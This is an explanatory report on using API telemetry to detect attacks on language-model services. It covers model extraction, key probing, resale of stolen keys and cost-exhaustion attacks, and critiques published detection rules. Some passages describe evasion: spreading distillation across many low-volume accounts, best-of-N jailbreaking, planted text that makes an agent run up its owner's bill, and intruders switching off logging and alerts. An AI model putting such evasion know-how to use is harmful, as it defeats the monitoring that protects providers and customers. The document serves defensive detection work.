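# Telemetry metrics for detecting attacks on language-model services

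## What a language-model service records, and the attacks it looks for

A language-model service runs a large language model on its own computers and sells access to it over the internet. Customers' programs reach the model through an API (application programming interface), and customers pay by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. The service records who sent each request, when, how long it was, how it ended and what it cost. Engineers need these records, called telemetry, to find faults and bill customers. Security teams search them for attacks, such as an outsider using the model's answers to copy it or a thief spending a customer's money.

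Few of these fields exist for security, and none records the sender's intent. An analyst has to infer intent from counts, times and outcomes, so it matters exactly what each record holds and who can read it.

### One request, from arrival to bill

When a program sends a prompt to a model on Amazon Bedrock, the service through which Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models from several makers, it includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the account that pays. The service checks the key, identifies the account, and records the time, the sender's network address and the user agent, a line of text in which the sender's software gives its name and version. AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail* shows a sample of the resulting entry in CloudTrail, AWS's audit log. The entry contains the user's name, an ID for the key (not the secret itself), the network address,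 a user agent for a common Python library, and the name of the model.

The request also carries settings. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, an open-source project's shared vocabulary of field names, lists several, including the maximum length of the answer, the temperature (how random the choice of words is) and the number of alternative answers requested. A safety filter may check the prompt before the model reads it and the answer before it goes out. A filter trigger is an event in which the filter flags or blocks something. On Bedrock, the record of a trigger can include the kind of content, the filter's confidence and the action it took.

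Then the model starts to write. The delay between sending the request and receiving the first piece of the answer is the time to first token; the time to the last piece depends largely on how much the model writes. A finish reason shows whether the model came to a natural end or hit the length limit. A request that fails leaves an error code instead, for instance because the key lacks permission or a setting lies out of range. The token counts come last, and the bill follows from them:

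cost = input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price

Many services charge less for input tokens cached from an earlier request. Under OpenTelemetry's conventions, the input count includes these cached tokens, so an analyst who adds the cached-token count to it counts them twice.

Even the request count can be wrong. Many programs ask the service to stream the answer piece by piece, so the token count is unknown until the stream ends. CloudTrail then writes a second event for the call, which in AWS's sample reports 18,694 input tokens and 356 output tokens. This event has the same name, user, address and user agent as the first, and only the event-type field distinguishes them. If the customer's log also collects what AWS calls data events, it receives a copy of each, so one request can appear four times.

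### Who sees which fields

The same request leaves different records with different parties.

| Field | Provider serving its own model | Cloud customer who owns the key | Operator of a self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and key | For every customer | Its own users, roles and keys | Whatever login system it has built |
| Address, user agent | Yes | Yes, in the audit log | Yes |
| Time, model, settings | Yes | Time and model; most settings only in an optional log | Yes |
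| Token counts | Yes | Yes, as totals or per request | Yes |
| Filter result | Yes | For its own filters, in an optional log | If it runs a filter |
| Error code | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Latency | Yes, including time in the queue | As its own program or the cloud's metrics measure it | Yes, with the load on each processor |
| Prompt and answer | As its retention terms allow | If it turns logging on | If it saves them |

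The provider has the widest view because it can compare thousands of customers and notice when two accounts behave alike. But it knows little about who uses each API key. A company that builds a chatbot for a million people may send all their questions through one account, and only that company knows which person asked what. A cloud customer sees only its own account's traffic, but it knows which jobs should be running at night. An operator who runs a model on its own machines can log every field, including processor temperature, but only for its own traffic.

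When a cloud company serves a model, the model's maker may see none of the traffic. AWS states that model makers have no access to Bedrock's logs or to customers' prompts and completions. However, AWS also lists a retention mode that lets Bedrock share data with makers, and certain models require it. A laboratory looking for attempts to copy its model can therefore miss traffic that passes through a cloud.

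Some fields are less trustworthy than others because the caller controls them. Bedrock fills in its optional log except for one set of tags, which the caller supplies to mark, for example, a team or a project. Anyone who holds the key can write those tags. The user agent is also self-reported by the program sending the request.

### Why the text is often missing

Prompt text could be used to answer many questions that counts leave open, but it is the field most often missing, sometimes because nobody has turned on logging. Bedrock can copy every prompt and answer into the customer's own storage, together with token counts and the caller's identity, but this is off by default, according to AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3*. Without it, AWS still provides totals of calls and tokens. OpenTelemetry also recommends that software collecting telemetry leave out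 instructions, prompts and answers unless the developer opts in, because they are sensitive and bulky.

The audit log, CloudTrail, records model calls without the prompt or the answer, as Brucato (2024) points out in *LLMjacking*, an account of thieves who meant to sell access through stolen cloud keys. Bedrock also has a second endpoint, bedrock-mantle, which accepts requests in the formats of OpenAI's and Anthropic's APIs. The optional prompt log does not capture calls made there. According to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail*, the audit log treats these calls as data events, which AWS records only if the customer asks and pays. By default, neither log records individual requests to bedrock-mantle.

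Providers keep text for a limited time or not at all. By default, OpenAI holds prompts, answers and classifier results in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, but it leaves out the text for customers approved for zero data retention. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company by default keeps no conversation text unless a feature needs it. It makes exceptions for flagged content and for its most capable models, including Claude Fable 5.2, for which it requires 30 days' retention. Under a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic still stores the results of its safety classifiers, so there can be a record that a filter was triggered even when the text that triggered it was not kept.

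How much traffic AWS retains on Bedrock depends on the model. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS retains all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, except for eligible customers who have an exemption until the end of 2026. For most OpenAI models, it retains only what a classifier has flagged, so it keeps no text from ordinary-looking questions for abuse detection.

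Anthropic introduced its 30-day rule in June 2026, arguing that some attacks are visible only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that stolen credentials are hard to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour. OpenAI made a similar case that August in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), writing that its existing checks for zero-retention customers judged each interaction separately.

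Both companies have since designed systems that search across requests while the text stays in storage that the customer controls. Anthropic's system sends its alerts to the customer. OpenAI's system sends the full alert to the customer and only its category and severity to OpenAI. The reasoning for longer retention is reasonable, but neither announcement gives a figure for the attacks it has exposed.

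### Four kinds of attack

Extraction is collecting a model's answers in order to copy its abilities. MITRE's *Extract AI Model*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes how an attacker queries the model repeatedly, gathers the answers into a dataset, and trains a separate model to imitate them. Training one model on another's answers is called distillation, a common technique that is legitimate when the owner of the copied model agrees. RAND's *Model Extraction* mentions thousands of question-and-answer pairs and rates the difficulty as low to moderate. The attacker needs many useful answers, but can collect them slowly and through several accounts, and every request can be a reasonable question.

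Probing is sending requests to learn what a key, an endpoint (an address where the service accepts requests) or a safety filter will allow. The prober learns from errors and refusals, and the answer itself hardly matters. An error can show whether a key works, and a refusal can show what a filter blocks. Testing a key may take a single request, while testing a filter can take hundreds.

Scripted abuse is automated use that breaks the service's rules. The main example is reselling access through stolen keys. The reseller needs keys that work, owners who do not notice the bill, and answers good enough that buyers come back. Most of the requests will therefore succeed, and many will look like ordinary requests.

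Resource exhaustion attacks use up a service's computing capacity, or its owner's money, through costly requests. MITRE's *Cost Harvesting* distinguishes a high volume of simple queries from a low volume of complex ones. MITRE's *Excessive Queries* notes that a flood of simple queries also makes honest users wait, and MITRE's *Resource-Intensive Queries* notes that a few heavy queries may be harder to detect. MITRE's *Denial of AI Service* is a separate entry for attacks meant to degrade or shut down the service. The attacker needs generous limits on length or spending and can discard the answers. The attacker does not always need an account, because text planted where a victim's AI agent will read it can make the agent run up its owner's bill.

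Catalogues group these attacks differently. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, from a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, puts denial of service, "denial of wallet" and model extraction together. All three are easier when a service has no limits on use, so the grouping helps someone who is setting limits. It helps less with detection, because an attacker who extracts a model slowly never strains the service. MITRE's distinction between cost harvesting and resource hijacking is more useful for detection. A hijacker, such as a reseller of stolen keys, wants the computing for its own purposes, and the victim's bill is a by-product.

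### Baselines, windows and error rates

A baseline is the record of normal use against which a detector compares new traffic. It can be drawn from the account's own past or from customers in general, and the choice often determines whether the detector flags the account. For example, an account with heavy use looks unusual compared with other customers but normal compared with its own previous month. A new account has no history to use as a baseline, and if an attacker has run an account from the start, the attack looks normal against that account's history.

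A window is the set of requests that a detector analyzes together, such as one account's last hour or 1,500 successive queries. Short windows allow quick detection but miss slow attacks. Long windows require more storage, and if a provider deletes text after 30 days, a window on text can't cover more than those 30 days.

The false positive rate is the share of honest cases that a detector flags. The true positive rate is the share of attacks that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are attacks. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 honest accounts and 100 attacking ones, and flags 20 of the honest accounts and 80 of the attacking ones. Its false positive rate is 2%, its true positive rate is 80%, and its precision is also 80%, because 80 of the 100 flagged accounts are attacking. Precision falls as attacks become rarer, even if the other two rates stay the same.

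These figures mean little without their units. Even a false positive rate of 1% per request would produce about 20 false alarms a night for a legitimate account that sends 2,000 requests each night.

### Unusual, automated, malicious

Unusual traffic is far from a baseline. Automated traffic comes from a program rather than a person typing each request. Malicious traffic serves a purpose that harms the service or its customers. Telemetry can directly measure how unusual traffic is and often gives good evidence that it is automated, but malice must always be inferred. On an API, automation is almost no evidence of malice, because APIs are made for programs to use.

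Elastic, which makes software for searching logs, published a sample rule for "potential denial of service or resource exhaustion attacks". The rule lists any account with at least two requests in a day that exceed 8,000 input or output tokens, or a similar limit on request size. Elastic called the threshold simple and meant it for basic cases. The rule finds long requests, which may or may not be attacks. AWS's own sample of a streamed call has 18,694 input tokens, more than twice the token limit.

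Five invented accounts show how the notions come apart:

| Account | What it does | Unusual? | Automated? | Malicious? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark company | Reruns the same 2,000 test prompts every night | Beside other customers, yes; beside its own past, no | Yes | No |
| The coding agent | Works on a developer's software and sends long contexts | In length, yes | Yes, at a person's request | No |
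| The harvester | Collects answers for copying at 25 requests a day, as one of 1,000 linked accounts | Alone, hardly | Yes | Yes |
| The reseller | Sells access through stolen keys | Beside the key owner's past, usually | In part | Yes |
| The costly client | Sends a few requests, each very expensive to answer | In cost per request, yes | Perhaps | Yes |

Each of the harvester's 1,000 accounts sends 25 requests a day, fewer than many people type. Together they send 25,000 a day, or 750,000 in 30 days, but only someone who can tell that the accounts belong together can measure the attack's size. The reseller uses a program to hand out keys, but the buyers may be people typing ordinary questions, so a test for automation could flag none of them. An honest customer with a few very hard problems could send exactly the same requests as the costly client.

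## Request and token volume

Volume is the easiest metric to monitor because a service already counts requests and tokens for billing. However, honest customers can use the service as heavily as attackers do, and "heavy" use can mean several things.

The request rate is the number of requests an account, key or user sends in a time window, divided by the length of the window. Input tokens are the tokens the model reads, and output tokens are the ones it writes. The output-to-input ratio is output tokens divided by input tokens. Cost per key is the total cost of the requests made with a given API key. Share of quota used is an account's usage divided by its limit for the period. The limit can be a number of requests, tokens or dollars, or the allowance in a flat-fee subscription.

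Cloud companies define some of these metrics more narrowly. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud, reports utilization to customers who reserve a fixed amount of capacity. Utilization is the percentage of their reserved capacity that they have used, and Azure starts rejecting calls when it reaches 100%. It measures one customer's use of their reservation, not how busy the servers are.

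### Why requests and tokens disagree

These measures can rank the same customers differently. The table shows an hour of traffic from three of the invented accounts, at invented prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with no discount for cached text.

| Account | Requests | Input tokens | Output tokens | Output ÷ input | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benchmark company | 2,000 | 500,000 | 200,000 | 0.4 | $3.00 |
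| The coding agent | 40 | 1,600,000 | 24,000 | 0.015 | $3.44 |
| The harvester, one account | 1 | 300 | 900 | 3 | $0.01 |
| The harvester, all 1,000 accounts | 1,000 | 300,000 | 900,000 | 3 | $9.60 |

The benchmark company sends 50 times as many requests as the coding agent and pays less. The agent's prompts are long because it resends the conversation with every call. In this example, the prompt grows evenly from 20,000 to 60,000 tokens over 40 calls, so the calls average 40,000 prompt tokens and total 1.6 million. Only 60,000 of those tokens are new. The rest repeat earlier prompts, and the service may have them in its cache. One of Microsoft's metrics, active tokens, subtracts cached tokens from the total. With perfect caching, the agent would have 84,000 active tokens for this hour, while the plain total would be 1,624,000, about 19 times as many.

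Rejected requests raise the request count but may use no tokens, so someone can test thousands of stolen keys without raising the token total.

The ratio of output to input tokens is weaker evidence of an attack than it looks. *LLM token theft exposes the hidden cost of free AI inference*, from NHIMG, a group that works on machine identities, lists unusually high ratios among the signs of free-trial abuse. Someone harvesting the model's answers also has a high ratio, since short questions draw long answers, but so does anyone who asks for an essay in one line. An attacker who wants to copy the model's skill at grading long documents would have a ratio close to zero, because the grades are much shorter than the documents.

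A rule that counts requests will therefore flag different people from a rule that counts tokens. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing* (2026) counts only requests, flagging any identity that makes 500 or more successful calls to one model within a short window. Elastic wrote it to catch membership inference, in which an attacker sends hundreds or thousands of similar queries to find out whether a particular text was in the model's training data. The benchmark company would trigger the rule if it sent its 2,000 prompts in a burst, but the coding agent's 40 calls would not. Elastic acknowledges that chat applications, agents, evaluation runs and load tests will exceed any fixed threshold, and that slow or distributed probing will stay under it.

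### Elastic's rule for high token use

Elastic's rule for tokens is *Potential Abuse of Resources by High Token Count and Large Response Sizes* (2024), which the company last updated in September 2026. It reads Bedrock's optional log of model calls, so it works only for customers who have turned that log on. Every ten minutes it searches the last 60 minutes and works out three numbers for each user: the length of the largest prompt, the number of calls, and the average length of the answers. It keeps a user only if

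- the largest prompt exceeds 5,000 tokens,
- there are more than 10 calls, and
- the answers average more than 500 tokens.

It then computes a score and keeps users who score above 10:

score = (largest prompt ÷ 1,000) × calls × (average answer ÷ 500)

This last test removes nobody, so the score only sorts the list. Anyone who has passed the other three tests has a first factor above 5, a second above 10 and a third above 1, so their score is already above 5 × 10 × 1 = 50. Because calls come in whole numbers, the true floor is 55, and a cut-off would have to be higher than that to have any effect.

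The query uses a user's largest prompt, so one long prompt is enough to raise the score, although Elastic describes the rule as a way to find users who "consistently" generate high input token counts. Suppose a user submits a 6,000-token contract, then asks ten short, unrelated questions, and the answers average 600 tokens. The score is 6 × 11 × 1.2, or about 79, which is the same as for a user who submits eleven such contracts.

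The coding agent easily matches the rule. Its largest prompt is 60,000 tokens, it makes 40 calls, and its answers average 600 tokens, so it scores 60 × 40 × 1.2 = 2,880. Because the searches overlap, the same burst of work can match about six times. Elastic lists authorized heavy use as a false positive and tells analysts to check for a business reason. It also labels the rule's noise as low, which may be true in a company where few people send long prompts, but not where every developer runs an agent. Elastic wrote the rule in May 2024, when a 5,000-token prompt was probably a better sign of unusual activity than it is now.

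If the agent's answers were slightly shorter, averaging 450 tokens, it would fail the third test and drop off the list, although its bill would fall only from $3.44 to $3.38. The length of its answers determines whether anyone looks at it, even though input makes up 93% of its cost.

The harvester triggers no alert because each of its accounts sends about one 300-token question an hour, which is below the thresholds for prompt length and calls. Pooling the accounts would not trigger an alert either, because although they make 1,000 calls an hour with answers that average 900 tokens, no prompt comes near 5,000 tokens. Real campaigns can also have low volume per account. In those that Anthropic disclosed in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, a third of what the benchmark company sends in a night.

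The rule finds long contexts combined with fairly long answers, which is a reasonable starting point for detecting costly use. Elastic now files it under MITRE's entries for cost harvesting and denial of service. The rule is of little use for detecting extraction.

### Elastic's rule for model theft

Elastic has a separate rule for extraction from models on Azure, *Potential Azure OpenAI Model Theft* (2025), updated in October 2026. It too searches the last hour every ten minutes. The query selects ListKey operations from Azure's audit log and groups them by resource, meaning one customer's deployment of the service. For each resource, it counts the events and finds the greatest response length. The rule raises an alert if a resource has at least 100 such events or a response length of at least 1,000,000. Either condition is enough, whereas the Bedrock rule requires a user to meet all its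 conditions.

Elastic's rule covers requests to list API keys, not questions put to the model, although its description mentions unauthorized API calls and large data transfers. A key-listing event means that somebody read out the API keys, as Journey of the Geek (2023), a blog about Azure, explains. Calls to the model go into another log category, RequestResponse, which Elastic's *Azure OpenAI Integration* lists separately from the audit category. The query excludes RequestResponse, so any response length it checks belongs to a request for keys, and a short list of keys seems unlikely to reach a length of a million.

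Neither hypothetical account would trigger this rule. The coding agent needs its key only once for its 40 calls, so it generates at most one of the events the rule counts. The harvester can collect 750,000 answers a month without listing a key. The most likely trigger is a legitimate deployment script that fetches the key again for each of a hundred jobs an hour. The rule is relevant to stolen access, because an intruder in a company's cloud account may well read its keys, but the intruder needs to do so only once.

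Elastic's advice on false positives has the same flaw. Elastic warns that scripts making frequent API calls and large transfers during model updates may trigger the rule, but neither would match unless it also listed keys. Elastic says it used generative AI to write this guide and then reviewed it, which may explain the mismatch. An analyst who installs the rule because of its title will wrongly believe that it monitors for extraction.

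Another Elastic rule, *Potential Denial of Azure OpenAI ML Service*, does count model calls on Azure. It flags any resource that receives ten or more chat requests in one minute with an average request length of at least 5,000. The count combines everyone who shares the resource, so fifteen developers, each running an agent that makes 40 calls an hour, would together average ten calls a minute.

### Three indicators from US security agencies

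Fixed thresholds treat all customers alike, whereas NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) proposes indicators that compare volume with something the provider knows about the customer. The US agencies' advisory, issued in September, accuses six companies of extracting answers from American models through millions of requests. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations the next day, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

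One indicator is how much an account uses relative to the plan it pays for. The agencies report that the accused companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access* describes resellers who split plans among several users or sell unused quota. The indicator assumes that an honest subscriber leaves much of the allowance unused, because one person sleeps and takes weekends off. That assumption fails for an honest subscriber who leaves a coding agent running overnight. The comparison is also uninformative for customers who pay by the token, since their payments rise with their use.

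The agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that go straight to maximum use, on the assumption that honest customers test a service first and build up gradually. Many do, but a company that moves a finished product over from another provider brings all its traffic on the first day, and so does an existing customer who opens a second account for a new department. The indicator is useful only at the start of an account's life, so it can't detect the takeover of an older account.

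The remaining indicator, enterprise-scale throughput, is traffic as heavy as a large company would produce. Such traffic is normal on a large company's account, so the indicator is useful only if the provider knows which customers are large and if honest small customers stay small. A three-person startup with a popular app would look suspicious. eSecurity Planet cautions that heavy enterprise work produces some of the same signals as extraction, so volume alone is not enough to show malice. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) says the same of benchmarking and predicts that such judgements will produce both false positives and false negatives.

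These indicators are still better than a threshold alone. Round-the-clock use of a subscription meant for one person needs an explanation, though the explanation is often innocent.

The total size of a campaign is no better at separating attacks from legitimate use. Lawfare notes that Google cited an extraction attack of 100,000 queries, while Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges. The benchmark company sends as many requests as the attack Google cited in 50 nights. According to SecureWorld, the advisory describes campaigns of thousands to millions of queries on a single topic as far beyond legitimate use. That may well be true of millions, but anyone who tests models routinely sends thousands in a night.

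### Comparing an account with its own past

The other alternative to fixed thresholds is to compare each account with its own history. This avoids flagging the benchmark company and should flag the reseller, but the results depend heavily on which past activity counts as history.

Splunk's *AWS Bedrock Claude excessive use of tokens*, a rule from another maker of log-search software, shows how this can go wrong. For each identity it computes the mean length of the model's answers and their standard deviation, a measure of how widely the lengths vary. It flags the identity if

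longest answer > mean + 2 × standard deviation

By default, Splunk's rule runs once an hour on 60 minutes of logs, so each identity's baseline comes from the same hour the rule is checking, although Splunk describes the baseline as historical. A very long answer therefore raises both the mean and the standard deviation it is compared with.

A threshold set two standard deviations above the mean cannot flag any call until there are at least six, if the mean and standard deviation include the call being tested. The largest of n values can exceed the mean by at most (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations, which is 1.79 for five calls. For example, if four answers have 100 tokens and a fifth has 10,000, the mean is 2,080 and the standard deviation is about 4,427. The threshold is then about 10,935 tokens, so the 10,000-token answer does not trigger an alert.

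With many calls, the rule instead picks out busy users. If answer lengths followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of them would lie above the threshold, and a user with 100 calls in the hour would have roughly a 90% chance of at least one. A client whose answers all run to the same length limit is not flagged, because its longest answer equals its mean. Splunk ships the rule switched off and appropriately treats a match as one input to a risk score, not as an alert by itself.

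A better baseline uses only past traffic. For example, a provider could compare each account's token count today with its daily average over the previous 30 days, and raise an alarm if today's count is more than double that average. If someone used a stolen key and increased the account's traffic tenfold, the alarm would go off that day.

Comparing each day's use with the average of the previous 30 days misses slow growth, because the average rises along with the traffic. A legitimate startup whose use grows by 2% a day is always at only about 1.34 times that average, so it never triggers an alert, even though after 180 days it uses 35 times as much as when it began. Abuse that grew at the same rate would produce the same pattern. Adding a fixed ceiling would eventually catch it, but the ceiling would also flag large legitimate customers.

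A product launch causes the opposite error, a false alarm. If a company releases an app and its traffic rises tenfold overnight, the alarm sounds from the first day until the average catches up two weeks later. The alarm would also stop after two weeks if the rise came from a theft that nobody had investigated, because the thief's traffic would by then count as the account's normal use.

The customer can often settle the matter, since it knows whether it launched anything.

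### Attacks on the customer's bill

Volume metrics are most useful against what OWASP calls denial of wallet, an attack that runs up the key owner's bill. The harm is the money spent, whatever the attacker's motive, so cost per key measures it directly.

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' incident-response team, described several such cases in August 2026. Thieves find keys in code repositories and poorly secured file shares, or steal them through malicious software packages that developers install. They feed the keys into "transfer stations", proxy services that sell access to many models at a fraction of the official price. In some cases, transfer stations were using exposed credentials within minutes, and the credentials' owners faced nearly a million dollars in charges before anyone found and stopped the theft. Brucato's earlier estimate of about $46,000 a day for a stolen cloud login looks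 moderate by comparison.

According to Unit 42, a transfer station can make tens of millions of calls a day, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. That is roughly a cent per call. A rule that flags unusually expensive requests would therefore miss the theft, which would be visible only in the total cost.

The loss also depends on how often the owner checks spending. Many providers set no token limit and bill at the end of a cycle, so the owner may learn of the theft from the invoice. At $240,000 a day, an owner who checks hourly loses about $10,000 before the first warning, while one who checks weekly loses $1.68 million. Owners can get a good enough estimate of spending long before the invoice arrives by multiplying token counts by list prices. Unit 42 recommends spending limits with alerts for any drastic change from an established baseline, and warns that victims have very little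 chance of getting their money back.

Intruders can interfere with the measurements. Someone who steals a developer's privileged login, rather than a single key, can create new keys, remove billing limits, and switch off usage alerts and logging. Spreading usage across new keys keeps the cost per key low while the account's total climbs. Without logs, a rule like Elastic's for Bedrock can't detect the attack. It is safer for the owner to monitor the whole account's total spending, with an alarm that the developer's login can't disable.

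A hard spending limit caps the loss from a stolen key, but once the thief has used up the month's budget, the service also rejects the owner's requests, causing an outage. An alert set well below the limit gives the owner time to replace the key before that happens.

Request and token volume can reveal spending but not its cause. Unit 42 reports that many buyers at transfer stations are developers looking for cheap access, so the traffic under a stolen key may come from coding agents doing ordinary work, with prompts as long and bills as high as a legitimate firm's. A loop in the owner's own program can also cost as much as a thief's use of the key. The owner doesn't need to know the cause before acting, because unplanned spending is reason enough to suspend a key and investigate.

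A provider looking for extraction is in a weaker position because the harvester looks like a good customer in the sales figures. At the invented prices above, it pays about $7,200 a month for its 750,000 answers, and it pays on time.

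## When requests arrive

Each of the harvester's accounts sends 25 questions a day. The daily total would be the same whether they arrived about an hour apart or all within one minute. Arrival times distinguish the two patterns, and a service that logs its requests already has them.

Timing refers to when requests arrive. It is easy to confuse with latency, which is how long the service takes to answer. The client chooses when to send, while latency depends on the server and on the length of the answer. If a program sends a request at 12:00:00, receives the last of the answer at 12:00:03 and sends its next request at 12:00:04, the gap between requests is four seconds and the latency is three.

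Latency can affect the gaps between requests, because many programs wait for one answer before they send the next request. If a program pauses for one second after each answer, an answer that takes ten seconds produces an eleven-second gap. Khilar (2026), in *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, calls such a client a closed loop. An open loop sends requests without waiting for answers, as a relay does when it forwards other people's questions as they come in.

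CloudTrail logs two events for each streamed answer. An analyst who counts the second event as another request could, for example, mistake a four-second gap between requests for two gaps of three seconds and one second.

### Gaps and burstiness

A gap is the time between two consecutive arrivals from the same account. For a series of gaps with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

coefficient of variation = σ ÷ μ

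burstiness B = (σ − μ) ÷ (σ + μ)

The coefficient is 0 for perfectly even gaps and has no upper limit. B expresses the same information on a scale from −1 for perfectly regular gaps to 1 for extremely bursty ones. Goh and Barabási introduced B, according to *Computational Human Dynamics* (2019).

| Gaps in seconds | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 61, 59, 60, 60 | 60 | 0.63 | 0.01 | −0.98 |
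| 5, 40, 12, 600, 8 | 133 | 233.8 | 1.76 | 0.27 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 6.2 | 5.5 | 0.88 | −0.06 |

A job that runs every minute would produce gaps like those in the first row, which differ from their mean by 0, 1, −1, 0 and 0 seconds. The squared differences average 0.4, which has a square root of 0.63. Dividing 0.63 by the mean of 60 gives a coefficient of about 0.01, and B is −59.37 ÷ 60.63, or −0.98.

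In the second row, one gap of 600 seconds raises the mean to 133 seconds, although the other four gaps are 40 seconds or less. B is 100.8 ÷ 366.8, or 0.27. A coding agent could produce this series by making a few quick calls and then waiting ten minutes while the developer reads the result.

The third row shows a program that doubles its wait after each failed attempt, a common way to retry. Its coefficient is close to 1, the value for random arrivals, although the program follows a fixed rule. Neither the coefficient nor B depends on the order of the gaps. *Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (2024) describes the memory coefficient, which measures correlations between gaps.

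Short series also distort B. Five gaps can't have a coefficient above 2 or a B above 0.33, so the 0.27 in the second row is close to the maximum. *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences* (2016) proposes an alternative measure for this reason. An average rate is even less informative. Figures from GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, work out to about one session every 12 seconds for one scan, but the sessions could have been evenly spaced or grouped in a few large bursts.

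Two other measures use the same timestamps. The first, hours of activity, is the number of hours in a day or week in which an account sends at least one request. A harvester account that spaces its questions evenly is active in all 24 hours of the day, which no person could keep up. An honest customer who runs an automated report every hour would have the same score.

Simultaneous requests are those in progress at the same moment. Their average number is the arrival rate multiplied by the average time to answer, so two requests a second at three seconds each make six. The number therefore depends partly on how fast the server answers. If answers took six seconds at the same arrival rate, there would be twelve. Khilar uses a similar calculation to estimate how many workers (parallel closed loops) are using a group of keys. If each worker waits three seconds for an answer and then pauses for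 one, two requests a second require eight workers.

### Random streams and shared keys

In a Poisson stream, requests arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate. The time since the last request doesn't help predict when the next will arrive. The standard deviation of the gaps equals their mean, so the coefficient of variation is 1 and B is 0. Such a stream looks less even than most people expect. With an average gap of 60 seconds, about 8% of gaps are under 5 seconds and about 5% are over three minutes.

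Merging many independent streams of requests tends to produce a Poisson stream, even if each one is regular. Suppose 1,000 programs start at unrelated moments and each sends a request exactly every 1,000 seconds. The gaps between any one program's requests have a coefficient of variation of 0. If all the programs share one key, the requests on that key arrive one second apart on average, and the gaps between them have a coefficient of variation of about 1.

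The same happens when a chatbot company sends all its users' questions through one API key. Each person's pauses, working hours and habits are hidden in the merged stream. The stream is close to Poisson only if the users act independently and no small group dominates the traffic. Over a whole day the coefficient will usually be higher, because most users sleep at similar times.

A reseller's traffic can merge in the same way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) accuses Moonshot of relaying almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days, through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. That is about 56 requests per account, or roughly one every four hours. The requests came from real customers, so a test for machine-like timing would have found little.

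### How real traffic arrives

Production traffic is usually burstier than a Poisson stream. *ServeGen* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3.54 billion requests to 12 models on Alibaba's cloud over four months. The coefficient of variation of the gaps between requests was often above 1, and no single distribution fitted the gaps for every model. Burstiness also changed from day to day. Traffic to the largest general-purpose model was bursty on Monday and Tuesday and steady by Thursday.

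Xiang and colleagues suspect that programs submitting requests in batches cause many of the bursts. Traffic to a role-playing model, which people typically use through chatbots, was not bursty at any time on the day they examined. For one small general-purpose model, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests, and a burst on Tuesday night coincided with a peak from one large client. A sudden burst therefore often comes from a large client.

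Traffic to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had a coefficient mostly near or below 1. It came from 25,913 clients, and the ten largest sent only half of the requests. Merging traffic from many independent users should produce roughly this result, though Xiang and colleagues also attribute it to the steady rhythm of conversations, in which users tended to ask follow-up questions about 100 seconds after the previous question.

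*A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 6.12 billion requests sent over a year to Chutes, a platform that hosts many models. When a user sent another request to the same model, it came within 0.1 seconds of the previous one about half the time, and within ten seconds about 80% of the time. Nobody can type a request in 0.1 seconds, so programs must send much of the traffic.

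These percentages count requests, so the busiest accounts dominate them, and they don't show that half of the users are programs. In three one-hour samples that Khilar took from the same data, the ten largest accounts sent 77% to 87% of requests. The typical gap per user was on the order of minutes for most of the year. A rule against sub-second gaps could therefore flag most of the platform's traffic but relatively few of its customers.

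*FineServe* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.48 billion requests on a global marketplace for models, calculated the coefficient of variation from the number of requests in each second rather than from the gaps between requests. A Poisson stream averaging 100 requests a second has a coefficient of 0.1 when calculated from counts and 1 when calculated from gaps. Busier streams automatically score lower on the count-based measure, which may partly explain why the smallest models appeared to have the most even traffic.

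The result also depends on the window. The smallest models in the marketplace data had the most even traffic within five minutes but were among the most uneven within an hour, when the busiest 5% of seconds contained up to 15–18% of requests. *DualScale* (2026) reports bursts at every timescale from seconds to hours in a week of traffic on Microsoft's Azure. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) cites a 213-day Azure record in which burstiness changed sharply from one 20-minute window to the next. A fixed threshold for the coefficient would produce many alerts in one window and few in another, even if the amount of abuse stayed the same.

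Daily traffic patterns also vary between studies. Xiang and colleagues found that traffic peaked in the afternoon and was low in the early morning, while Zhang and colleagues saw no pronounced daily cycle in total volume, which they attribute to customers being spread around the world. An analyst can infer little from night-time activity without knowing where the customer is and which jobs it runs.

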